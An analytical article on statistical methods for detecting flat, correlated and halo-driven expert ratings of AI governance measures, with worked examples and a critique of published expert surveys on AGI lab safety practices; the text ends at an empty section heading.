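# Undifferentiated and halo-driven ratings when experts assess many AI governance measures

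## What experts are asked, and three ways their answers can fail to separate measures

Governments, standards bodies and research institutes often ask experts to judge long lists of governance measures for artificial intelligence (AI). A governance measure is a rule, practice or institution meant to reduce risk from AI, such as an outside audit of a model before its release or a duty to report accidents. Experts usually rate each measure separately, and they often rate nearly all of them alike. The measures may be about equally good, but the experts may also have answered from an overall view of AI regulation, or picked the same box repeatedly because the questionnaire was long. Psychologists have studied such patterns for about a century, mostly in superiors' ratings of soldiers and employees, and they call the influence of an overall view on individual ratings the halo effect. There is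 little direct evidence of this effect among AI governance experts, so most claims about it are inferences from those other fields.

Suppose a government has the staff and legislative time to adopt five measures from a list of thirty. If a panel of experts approves of all thirty, officials learn that the list contains no obvious mistakes, but they still cannot tell which five to adopt. To choose, they need differentiation, the extent to which a respondent's answers distinguish one measure from another.

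### Agreement and risk effect

Researchers ask experts two main kinds of question. Agreement questions are about whether somebody should adopt a measure or whether it would work. Risk-effect questions are about how much adopting the measure would change the probability of a stated harm. Researchers could ask either kind about third-party audits, in which people from outside an AI company examine its model.

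*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses the agreement form. It reports the views of 51 experts on 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are mainly companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The audit statement, as worded in the team's summary, *New Survey*, is "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Respondents chose from five answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or "I don't know". For the audit statement, 98% agreed, the same share as for six other practices.

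Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked about risk more directly in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures "would effectively reduce" four large-scale risks, including disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. They also described an audit more fully, as a government or independent body judging a model's safety before deployment, with enough technical access to test it. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it.

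Someone can think that companies should commission audits because audits are cheap, or because the public is owed an outside check, while expecting them to prevent very little. Changing "should" to "would effectively reduce" removes most of these other grounds for agreeing. But it leaves "effectively" undefined, and an agreement scale (answers running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") mixes up how large an effect is with how sure the respondent is of it. An expert who is certain that audits help slightly may strongly agree, while one who sees a one-in-three chance that audits help enormously may well choose the middle of the scale, even though the second expert expects more from audits on average.

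The risk-effect form is well developed in research on nuclear war. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and then how that probability would change if states implemented a particular policy. A similar question about audits might be, "What is the probability that AI causes more than a million deaths by the end of 2030 if the law does not require third-party audits, and what is it if the law does?"

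If *p*₀ is the probability without the measure and *p*₁ is the probability with it, the relative change is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₀. An expert who answers 4% without audits and 3% with them expects audits to remove a quarter of the risk, or one percentage point, while an expert who answers 4% and 3.96% expects them to remove a hundredth of it. Both could give the same answer, "agree", when asked whether audits would reduce the risk.

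The stated harm has to be definite, and researchers have set very different thresholds for it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about events that kill more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. An expert might reasonably expect audits to help a good deal with the smaller disaster and almost not at all with the larger one. Some forecasters have instead judged measures by their effect on a step on the way to harm. At a workshop that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran with the Future of Life Institute, participants judged policies on computer hardware by their effect on how many organisations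 would be at the forefront of AI in 2030.

A probability question also has to name the measure. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks, both under business as usual and if organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average answer fell from about 22% to 12%. That is a large effect on risk, but it is the effect of a package of measures. Each expert had to imagine what the package contained, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages. Nobody can work out from the answers how much of the fall, if any, comes from audits.

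Asking for numbers does not by itself produce distinctions. An expert can write "10% less risk" beside thirty measures as easily as "agree".

### Flat, correlated and attitude-driven ratings

The complaint that experts "rate everything the same" can refer to any of three patterns. The ratings may be flat, when one expert gives every measure nearly the same score. They may be correlated, when the experts who rate one measure high also rate the others high. Or they may be attitude-driven, when an expert's scores follow general support, meaning how much the expert favours or opposes regulating AI overall, apart from any view of a particular measure. The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

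Ratings are flat when each expert gives almost every measure the same score. For example, ten experts might score thirty measures from 1 to 5, each giving a 4 to nearly all of them and a 5 to a few at random. Supporters of regulation and sceptics answer alike, perhaps because 4 is a comfortable answer, so the ratings don't reflect general support for regulation. No expert has separated the measures, yet the ratings of different measures hardly correlate across experts, because the experts barely differ from one another.

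Experts' ratings of different measures can be correlated even when each expert distinguishes clearly between the measures. Suppose one expert gives audits 5, incident reporting 4 and registration of large training runs 3. Another gives 4, 3 and 2, and a third gives 3, 2 and 1. Any two of these measures are perfectly correlated across the three experts, yet all three experts put the measures in the same order with clear gaps between them, and an official could act on that order. Some experts may give higher ratings overall because they trust companies more to obey any rule, or because they use the top of the scale more freely, and neither reason is an attitude to regulation.

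Ratings would be attitude-driven if, for example, a panel scored a state licence for large models and a voluntary code written by the companies, and both supporters and opponents of regulation saw the code as a way to avoid a law. Supporters would give the licence 5 and the code 1, and opponents would do the reverse. No expert would give both measures the same score, and the correlation between the measures would be strongly negative, but every score would still depend on the expert's general support for regulation. One way this can happen is through the affect heuristic, which is judging risks and benefits by how good or bad something feels.

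An attitude that all the experts share can also bias their ratings without affecting the correlations. If every member of a panel favours regulation to the same degree, and this raises each score by one point, all the scores are too high, but comparing members will not reveal it. Panels on AI governance may well lean this way. Only a quarter of the people Uuk and colleagues approached took part. Industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of participants, and the researchers thought that the people most worried about AI might be overrepresented.

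High ratings are distinct from all three patterns. Saal, Downey and Lahey recount in *Rating the Ratings* (1980) that personnel psychologists in the 1920s already distinguished halo from a rater's habit of scoring high or low, and both from a rater's fear of making distinctions. The habit of scoring high was later called leniency, and the clustering of scores around any one point on the scale was called restriction of range. An expert who uses only the scores from 3 to 5 is lenient by the usual test, which is an average above the midpoint, but may still sort thirty measures into three useful groups.

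### Halo error and true halo

The idea of halo goes back to a 1920 study by the psychologist Edward Thorndike of the ratings that US Army officers gave their men. The officers scored each man separately on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Thorndike used the correlation coefficient to measure how closely the scores for different qualities moved together. The coefficient is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact step. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 manual, reports some of the results. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, scores for intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, scores for general ability for officer work correlated .67 with flying ability on average.

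Thorndike thought these figures were too high and too similar to describe the cadets accurately. Physique is poor evidence of intelligence, yet the judge's scores for the two were correlated almost as strongly as the scores for intelligence and leadership, which are plausibly related. Flying is a specialised skill that a good officer may lack. Thorndike's explanation was that a rater judges the whole man as good or inferior, and that this judgement influences every separate score.

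Halo error is similarity or correlation between ratings that comes from an overall impression and exceeds the real similarity of the things rated. Correlation that has another cause, such as a shared belief about enforcement, is not halo error, however high it is. Correlation that reflects a real relationship between the things rated is called true halo. The distinction goes back at least to Bingham's 1939 article *Halo, Invalid and Valid*. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) uses nearly the same terms for job performance, with true halo as the actual correlation between the qualities of the people rated and halo error as the effect of the rater's general impression.

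True halo could arise in AI governance because audits and incident reporting both depend on a regulator that can act on what it learns. An expert who thinks the regulator is strong has good reason to rate both measures high, and one who thinks it is weak has good reason to rate both low, so scores for the two measures will correlate. The instruction from Uuk and colleagues to assume a competent regulator should weaken this legitimate source of correlation, if respondents follow it. But measures also differ in how much less effective they are under a weak regulator, and ratings made under this instruction won't show that difference.

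Raters do not seem to track true halo closely. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between qualities varied widely, and had them rate what they saw either immediately or after a delay. The real correlations had only a small effect on the correlations between the ratings, and only extreme differences in the tapes produced reliable differences in the scores. A high correlation between ratings is therefore hard to interpret, since it may appear whether or not the things rated are really correlated. Murphy and colleagues (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, argued that research had failed to separate true from illusory halo, and called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied studies.

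Specialists disagree about whether they share a definition of halo. Saal and colleagues found the definitions in use fairly consistent, and blamed the confusion mainly on the many ways of calculating halo. Twelve years later, in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) concluded that there was no agreed definition. One disagreement relevant to AI is between a strong and a weak sense of halo. In the strong sense, an overall impression changes a specific judgement even when the rater has all the information needed to make that judgement independently. In the weak sense, the impression only fills gaps in the evidence and affects how the rater interprets ambiguous parts of it. Saal and colleagues report that only an experiment can demonstrate the strong sense. The weak sense probably fits experts on AI governance better, because they have little direct evidence of how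 much an audit lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If so, these experts use general impressions because they lack knowledge, and better information would help them more than a warning about bias.

The analogy with Thorndike's officers is limited because a survey of governance measures has many judges and only one subject. One officer rated 137 men, so Thorndike could hold the judge fixed and compute correlations across the men. In the survey, the measures correspond to the qualities the officer rated, and AI regulation as a whole corresponds to a single man. The correlations are therefore computed across experts and reflect everything on which the experts differ, including honest disagreement about how governments and companies behave. Thorndike could also use common knowledge about bodies and minds to argue that a correlation of .51 was too high, but nobody has a comparable figure for how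 strongly expert views on audits and incident reporting should correlate.

### What a useful answer would contain

An official choosing five measures from thirty needs an order, a size for each effect and a reason.

The official can identify the top five measures from a ranking, but needs estimates of each measure's effect to know how much is lost by replacing the fifth with the sixth, which may be far cheaper or easier to pass. In the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert expected a crisis communications network between nuclear-armed states to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and reviews of safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use to cut it by 20%. From the experts' median starting probability of 5%, those cuts come to 1.25 and 1 percentage points, a difference small enough that a moderate difference in cost could outweigh it.

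Experts' reasons show what a measure's effect depends on. The experts who wrote comments for Uuk and colleagues valued audits for their unbiased outside view, but warned that standard evaluation methods were missing and that auditors had to be independent and competent. An answer of "agree" leaves out these conditions, and a government that requires audits without meeting them may gain little.

Experts' reasons also help show where measures overlap. If the two nuclear policies worked independently, they would together leave 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the risk, a cut of 40%. The median expert estimated that all six policies in the study would cut the risk by only 50%. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but the gap is small enough to suggest that either the other four policies add little or several of the six prevent the same disasters. An official with a list of thirty AI measures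 faces the same uncertainty on a larger scale and would have to read the experts' explanations to learn which measures duplicate each other.

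## How to measure whether experts distinguish between measures

A rating that one expert gives one measure has several parts, and only some of them help an official choose between measures. Statisticians write the rating as a sum:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is expert *i*'s answer about measure *j*. The other symbols are:

- *μ*, the average of all the ratings. An enthusiasm for regulation that the whole panel shares raises this number.
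- *a*ᵢ, the expert's general level, or how far that expert's own average lies above or below *μ*.
- *b*ⱼ, the measure's average advantage, or how far the panel's average for that measure lies above or below *μ*. Sorting the measures by *b*ⱼ gives the panel's order.
- *c*ᵢⱼ, the expert's particular view of that measure. A former auditor might rate audits two points higher than the first three terms predict, and do so every time.
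- *ε*ᵢⱼ, noise, meaning whatever would change if the same expert answered the same question again next week.

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* applies the same model to physicians' treatment decisions, with patients in place of measures.

An expert's ratings are flat when *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ is close to zero for every measure. Ratings of different measures correlate strongly when experts' general levels vary a lot relative to everything else. Ratings are attitude-driven when *a*ᵢ or *c*ᵢⱼ follows general support, as in the example of the state licence and the voluntary code.

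*Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people rate artworks, points out that the general level of a person's ratings may reflect only how they use the scale, or may be part of their real evaluation. For example, an expert who expects an average risk reduction of 30% and one who expects 10% may really disagree about what regulation can achieve.

With one rating per expert and measure, nobody can separate the last two terms. If the first three terms predict a 3 for audits and the expert answers 5, the two extra points could be a settled opinion or a slip. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) leaves the *c*ᵢⱼ term out of its model for this reason. The usual remedy is to collect each rating twice. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* uses repeated ratings to separate personal taste from residual error,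 and treats people's agreement with themselves as an upper limit on their agreement with each other. Few experts would rate thirty measures twice, but they might repeat five or six.

Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) partly got around the problem in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. They analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts, who called each paper good, very good or exceptional. The papers accounted for 18% of the variance in the ratings, and the experts' general rating levels for 26%. The experts had also tagged most papers with labels such as "new finding" or "technical advance". Because the same labels recur across papers, Ward and colleagues could estimate how much extra credit each expert gave to each kind of paper, and so attribute part of the apparent noise to the experts' particular views. In this analysis, these preferences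 accounted for 49.5% of the variance, general rating levels for 11.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the tag information at random, the share for preferences fell to 0.6%.

The expert who rated a paper also chose its tags, so the tags may partly reflect the rating. In a survey on AI governance, researchers could avoid this problem by classifying the measures beforehand, for instance as binding or voluntary, and then estimating how much each expert favours the binding ones.

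### An invented panel

Suppose three experts estimate by what percentage each of four measures would reduce a stated risk.

| Expert | Audits | Incident reporting | Registration | Whistleblower protection | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Panel average | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

The total sum of squares, found by adding up the squared differences between each of the twelve answers and the overall average of 20, is 824. The experts' averages differ from 20 by 10, −10 and 0, and each covers four answers, so experts contribute 4 × (100 + 100 + 0) = 800. The measures' averages differ from 20 by 0, 2, −2 and 0, and each covers three answers, so measures contribute 3 × (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) = 24. These add up to 824, so none of the variation comes from particular views or noise.

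Differences between the experts' overall levels account for 97% of the variation, and differences between the measures account for 3%. Every pair of measures also correlates perfectly across the experts. Yet all three experts put incident reporting first and registration last, four percentage points apart, so neither the 97% share nor the perfect correlations show that the order is uninformative.

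If a fourth expert, D, answers 20 for every measure, the total is still 824 and the experts' part is still 800, but the measures' part falls to 18 and 6 is left over, because D's answers don't follow the order that the others share. The correlations between measures stay between 0.97 and 1, so nobody could tell from them that one of the four experts gave the same answer for every measure.

Anyone with a table of individual answers can do the same calculation. An analyst can also subtract each expert's average from that expert's ratings, which removes the expert's general tendency to rate high or low and leaves the distinctions between measures.

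### Indices for one expert

The simplest index of differentiation is the spread of one expert's answers, which is their standard deviation across the *m* measures:

*s*ᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ᵢ)² / *m* ]

where *x̄*ᵢ is the expert's own average. It is 1.41 for A, B and C and zero for D. A tutorial from GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, lists the standard deviation across one person's answers among its indicators of response quality. A small spread is a sign of flat ratings. It has no bearing on whether ratings correlate across experts or follow an attitude, and a large spread is no proof of thought, since someone who ticks boxes at random will have one.

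An expert who rates everything near the top of the scale has less room to differentiate. On a scale from *L* to *U*, ratings that average *x̄*ᵢ cannot have a standard deviation above √[(*U* − *x̄*ᵢ)(*x̄*ᵢ − *L*)]. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) corrects for this by dividing the observed standard deviation by the largest one possible at that average. If one expert gives eighteen measures a 5 and twelve a 4, and another gives eighteen a 3 and twelve a 2, both have a standard deviation of 0.49. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible value is 1.2 for the first expert and 1.96 for the second, so the first has used 41% of the available room and the second 25%. The correction cannot recover distinctions that the scale left no room to express, so the eighteen measures rated 5 are still tied.

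A second index is the share of identical answers, which is the number of times an expert gives his or her most common answer, divided by *m*. It is 50% for A, B and C and 100% for D. Roth (2025), in *resp_nondifferentiation*, the documentation for a piece of survey software, describes both this index and a related one, 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of answers at each point of the scale. The related index rises as an expert uses more of the points. Both indices also pick out flat ratings, but they ignore the distance between answers, so an expert who splits thirty measures evenly between 4 and 5 gets the same result as one who splits them evenly between 1 and 5.

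A rating scale's upper limit increases the share of respondents who give identical answers, even when everyone answers carefully. In *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, Reuning and Plutzer (2020) simulated 1,000 respondents who conscientiously answered five questions about satisfaction with life on a six-point scale. On average, 7.3% gave the same answer to all five. When the simulated questions measured satisfaction better and had less random error, the figure rose to 16.3%, and about 70% of these respondents had chosen "strongly agree" every time. Respondents whose satisfaction went beyond the top label all had to choose it. The 16.3% figure is not a benchmark for AI surveys, because the five questions were meant to measure a single thing and a list of governance measures is not.

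### Correlations and the first factor

The average correlation between measures describes the whole panel. If *r*ⱼₗ is the correlation between measures *j* and *l* across experts, the average over all pairs is

*r̄* = [2 / *m*(*m* − 1)] × Σ *r*ⱼₗ

This index measures correlated ratings directly, but it is of little use for detecting the other two patterns. It equals 1 for A, B and C, who agree on an order, and it would also equal 1 for three experts who answered 30, 10 and 20 respectively for every measure and so had no order. A low value is hard to interpret too. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies in which the qualities rated were more strongly correlated in reality than in the ratings. Random error alone can produce that result, because it weakens correlations.

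When nearly every answer is the top rating, one or two people can determine the correlation between two measures. Suppose 50 of 51 experts give both audits and incident reporting a 5, and the other gives both a 1. The correlation is exactly 1. If instead 49 experts give both a 5, one gives only audits a 1, and another gives only incident reporting a 1, the correlation is −0.02, even though the two panels are otherwise almost identical.

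Factor analysis summarizes the table of correlations through a few weighted sums of the measures. The first factor (strictly, the first principal component) is the sum that accounts for the most variation between experts. Its share of the variance is *λ*₁ / *m*, where *λ*₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table and *m* is the number of measures. When all pairs have the same positive correlation *r*, the share is [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *m*, so if thirty measures all correlate at 0.3, the first factor accounts for 32% of the variance. Small panels inflate this share, and with three experts it is at least half, whatever they answer.

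The first factor, unlike the average correlation, can capture attitudes that push ratings in opposite directions. If supporters of regulation rate two laws and two voluntary codes 5, 5, 1, 1 and opponents rate them 1, 1, 5, 5, the average correlation is −0.33, which makes the ratings look independent, but the first factor accounts for 100% of the variance. It also accounts for 100% among A, B and C, where nobody's attitude is known. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to ask about general support in a separate question and check whether experts' scores on the factor correlate with the answers. A ceiling distorts the factor's share of the variance as unpredictably as it distorts the correlations used to calculate that share.

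These indices can give contradictory results on the same data. Saal and colleagues recount a study in which police sergeants rated their officers on two kinds of form. The first form had less halo when measured by the correlations between qualities, the second had less when measured by the spread of each officer's scores, and principal components showed no difference. Correlation and spread are the two most common measures of halo, according to *Comments on the Measurement of Halo* (Fisicaro and Vance, 1994), which is part of a dispute over which of them is appropriate.

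### Reliability of the panel's order

An official who uses a panel's average ratings needs to know how far another panel of similar experts would reproduce the order. The index for this compares two mean squares, which are sums of squares divided by the number of independent comparisons behind them. For *n* experts and *m* measures, the mean square for measures, *MS*ₘ, is their sum of squares divided by *m* − 1. The residual mean square, *MS*ᵣ, is the leftover sum of squares divided by (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1). The reliability of the average order is then

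*R* = (*MS*ₘ − *MS*ᵣ) / *MS*ₘ

For A, B and C there is no residual variation, so *R* = 1. With D on the panel, *MS*ₘ is 18/3 = 6, *MS*ᵣ is 6/9 = 0.67, and *R* is 0.89. The experts' general levels do not enter the formula, so correlated ratings do not change *R*. Mondal and colleagues call this kind of reliability consistency and contrast it with agreement, which counts differences in level as error. For one expert drawn from a panel like A, B and C, consistency is 1 and agreement is 0.03. An official who wants to rank the measures should look at consistency, but the low agreement should concern one who wants to know how much risk a measure removes.

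The table below compares four small panels. In the third, A, B and C hold the same opinions as before, but the questionnaire caps answers at 25, so A has to answer 25 four times.

| Panel | Average spread | Average share of identical answers | Average correlation | First factor | Reliability of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.41 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.06 | 63% | 0.99 | 99.3% | 0.89 |
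| A, B and C, no answer above 25 | 0.94 | 67% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.75 |
| Three flat experts at 30, 10 and 20 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | undefined (0/0) |

A low *R* may come from flat ratings or from experts who distinguish clearly between the measures but disagree about them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI responses on mental health. A single expert's reliability was below 0.40 on every criterion, and on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the reliability of the three experts' average was only 0.22. The study interprets this as the experts holding different positions on what AI should do in this field. If so, much of the disagreement reflects each expert's particular views, and carelessness explains less of it.

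A high *R* may be due more to the size of the panel than to the clarity of any expert's judgement. If one expert's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* experts has reliability *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. For a panel of 51, the number that Schuett and colleagues surveyed, an *r* of just 0.15 gives the average a reliability of 0.90. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.31, and the group's average had a reliability of 0.99.

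Researchers sometimes overlook this effect of averaging. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an averaged reliability of 0.89 for reviewers' ratings of several systems, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is lowered by differences in level, ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 across the criteria. The paper attributes the gap to reviewers who scored at different levels but agreed strongly on which systems were better. But averaging must account for some of the gap, because Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares only how reviewers ordered the systems, was 0.50.

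The choice of items also affects *R*. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that people's ratings had more in common when the faces were more diverse. By the same logic, researchers could raise *R* by adding a few plainly useless measures to a list, without learning anything more about the best five. Conversely, a list of only good measures can make *R* too low. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations in which a restricted range among the people rated led to substantial underestimates of reliability.

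A ceiling usually lowers *R*, as in the third panel above, because it turns distinctions into ties. It also makes statistics of exact agreement unstable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters used a four-point scale to rate the feasibility of seven AI governance mechanisms, and one rater put five in the "currently deployable" category. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.74, and one changed rating would have raised it to 0.87. The paper gives more weight to the raw count of five exact matches and two differences of one step.

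Experts can also appear to agree more than they do when their answers are near the end of a scale. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable various groups are to each AI risk, and counted a consensus when 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. They found a consensus in 81% of the cases with a median of 5, the top of the scale, and in 14% of those with a median of 3, and concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The scale itself could cause part of that difference. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and experts round to the nearest whole number. If the curve is centred on 3, 87% of answers fall within a point of the median, which is short of consensus, but if it is centred on 5, 93% do, because everyone whose opinion lies above 5 has to answer 5.

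### Why a reliable order may be wrong

Reliability is about whether similar experts would rank the measures in the same order again, and they may well repeat a shared mistake. Suppose nine supporters of regulation and one opponent rate a state licence and a voluntary code. Each supporter gives the licence 5 and the code 1, and the opponent does the reverse. The licence's mean rating is 4.6 and the code's is 1.4, and *R* is 0.94. If the organisers had invited nine opponents and one supporter, the code would have won by the same margin with the same reliability.

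Removing a bias can lower reliability. Reuning and Plutzer simulated a survey on discrimination in which some respondents always denied it and others exaggerated it. Removing both groups brought the answers closer to the truth but lowered Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent answers are across questions, from 0.97 to 0.95. Something similar may happen with real raters. Saal and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Walter Borman whose data suggest that raters trained to avoid halo error agreed less with one another afterwards but described the people they rated more accurately.

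## Surveys that ask experts whether they agree with each measure

Uuk and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices when they wrote up their 2024 survey, by Schuett and colleagues the year before. Both teams asked experts how much they agreed with each item on a long list, and both found broad support for nearly all the items. The detailed results distinguish a few unpopular measures from the rest fairly well, but they give little help in choosing among the popular ones.

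### Fifty practices and little disagreement

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 experts to take a survey in spring 2023. Of the 51 who did, 25 worked at AGI labs. Everyone had to respond to 30 statements and could skip the other 20, each of which 36 to 39 people answered. The researchers scored answers from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree") and left "I don't know" out of the averages.

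The average across all 50 practices was 1.39, a little over a third of the way from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that labs should adopt a given practice. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 answers expressed disagreement. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2%, for avoiding the deployment of models much more capable than any existing ones. Every practice had a positive average. The lowest was 0.44, for notifying other labs before a deployment, which was the only practice that fewer than half of respondents supported.

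The practices below span the whole range of averages.

| Practice | Average | Strongly agree | Agree (strongly or somewhat) | Disagree (strongly or somewhat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 92.2% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 84.3% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.72 | 76.5% | 96.1% | 2.0% |
| Military-grade information security | 1.40 | 58.8% | 88.2% | 5.9% |
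| Registering large training runs with a state | 1.06 | 37.3% | 78.4% | 9.8% |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | 21.6% | 56.8% | 16.2% |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 10.5% | 42.1% | 13.2% |

Experts distinguished between practices mainly by how strongly they agreed. Among the seven practices that tied at 98% total agreement, the share of experts who strongly agreed ranged from 74.5% for an internal review before publishing research to 92.2% for risk assessment before deployment. Across the whole list, strong agreement ranged from 10.5% to 92.2%. Merging the two levels of agreement into one figure loses much of this differentiation.

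A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks under a single framework. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many didn't know the term, and say they should have explained it better. Experts answering purely from general support for regulation would probably have approved of an unfamiliar practice as readily as a familiar one. The "I don't know" answers are therefore some evidence that respondents judged each statement separately, but only mild evidence, because more than half still approved of the practice.

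### How reliable the order is

The published averages and variances allow a rough version of the variance calculation. The variance of the 50 averages is about 0.11, and the variance between experts' answers about a single practice averages 0.69. Differences between practices therefore account for roughly an eighth of the variation in the answers. The rest combines the experts' general levels of agreement, their particular views of single practices, and noise.

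An order based on one expert's answers would be poor, but averaging helps a great deal. After removing 98 answers of "I don't know", about 44 scored answers remain for each practice, and the reliability of the average order is approximately

*R* ≈ 1 − (0.69 / 44) / 0.106 ≈ 0.85

A second panel of similar experts would probably rank the measures in much the same order. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because this calculation counts differences between the experts' average levels of agreement as error. Schuett and colleagues posted their data online, without the demographic details, so anyone could subtract each expert's average and repeat the calculation.

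Most of this reliability comes from the lowest-rated practices. Seven practices have an average of 1.00 or less, and they account for just over half of the variance between practices. Four of the seven would require labs to notify somebody before deployment or to let researchers from rival labs examine a model. Among the 25 highest-rated practices alone, *R* drops to about 0.5. The ten highest averages range from 1.72 to 1.90, a spread no larger than expected from chance error alone.

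An official who wanted the five measures with the highest average ratings would include external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and leave out incident reporting. Their averages are 1.76 and 1.72, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so the choice between them would be close to random. The official could be much more confident in leaving out the notification of other labs.

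The scale's maximum score limits what a larger panel could add. Forty-three of the 51 respondents gave third-party audits that score, so the survey did not record any differences of opinion among them.

Schuett and colleagues also looked for groups of experts with similar answers. They used *k*-means clustering, which sorts people into a fixed number of groups by similarity, on each person's answers, sector and gender. Four groups fitted best, but they overlapped heavily. Two camps with opposite ratings, one favouring state oversight and the other self-regulation, should have been easier to see. The absence of clear groups is only weak evidence against such a split, because the sample was small and most answers were bunched at one end of the scale. The survey had no separate question about general support for regulation, so nobody can directly test how much that attitude explains the ratings.

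### Differences between labs, academia and civil society

Schuett and colleagues report an average agreement score of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. They describe the gaps between lab staff and each of the other two groups as statistically significant, but they found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice. One possible explanation is that lab staff rated everything a little higher without holding distinctive views about particular practices.

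Low statistical power would produce the same result. The sector tables cover 25 lab staff and 11 academics, and some of them skipped the optional statements. With the survey's typical spread of answers, the standard error of a difference between these two groups on one practice is about 0.3 points. Testing 50 practices also raises the chance of a false positive. To pass a standard correction for this, a difference would have to be around one point, which is two-thirds of the distance between the highest and lowest averages in the survey.

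The reported difference in overall level is itself doubtful. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every answer in one group with every answer in the other and counts how often the first is higher. This count, *U*, cannot be larger than the number of pairs. The paper's discussion gives group sizes of 25 lab staff and 13 academics, which make 325 pairs of people, but the reported *U* is 325,295. Schuett and colleagues must therefore have pooled all the ratings, treating each person's answers as if they came from up to 50 different people. Answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so pooling makes a difference look more certain than it is.

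The *U* of 1,106,715 reported for the comparison between labs and civil society is impossibly large. *U* cannot exceed the number of pairs of ratings, and there would have been only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs even if all 25 lab staff and all 13 people from civil society had answered every statement.

The paper's detailed tables don't reproduce the gap either. In those tables, the 50 averages for each sector have a mean of 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. The tables leave out a few academics and members of civil society, which might explain some of the discrepancy for those groups, but they include the same 25 lab staff whose average is 1.54 in the text. Until somebody explains the mismatch, it would be unwise to conclude that lab staff are more favourable to governance practices in general.

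The differences on single practices are more interesting, though none is statistically reliable. Academics gave an average of 1.45 to notifying a state before deployment, while lab staff gave it 0.55. Lab staff were also less supportive of pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, at 1.36 against 1.91 for everyone else in the sector tables. But they were much more supportive of letting researchers from other labs examine a model before its release, at 1.22 against 0.25. Lab staff may prefer scrutiny by their peers to scrutiny by governments, and a preference like that would cancel out in an overall average. The gap on notifying a state is about 2.8 times its standard error, which would normally be significant for a single comparison but is not after correcting for 50.

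### Agreement with abstract statements

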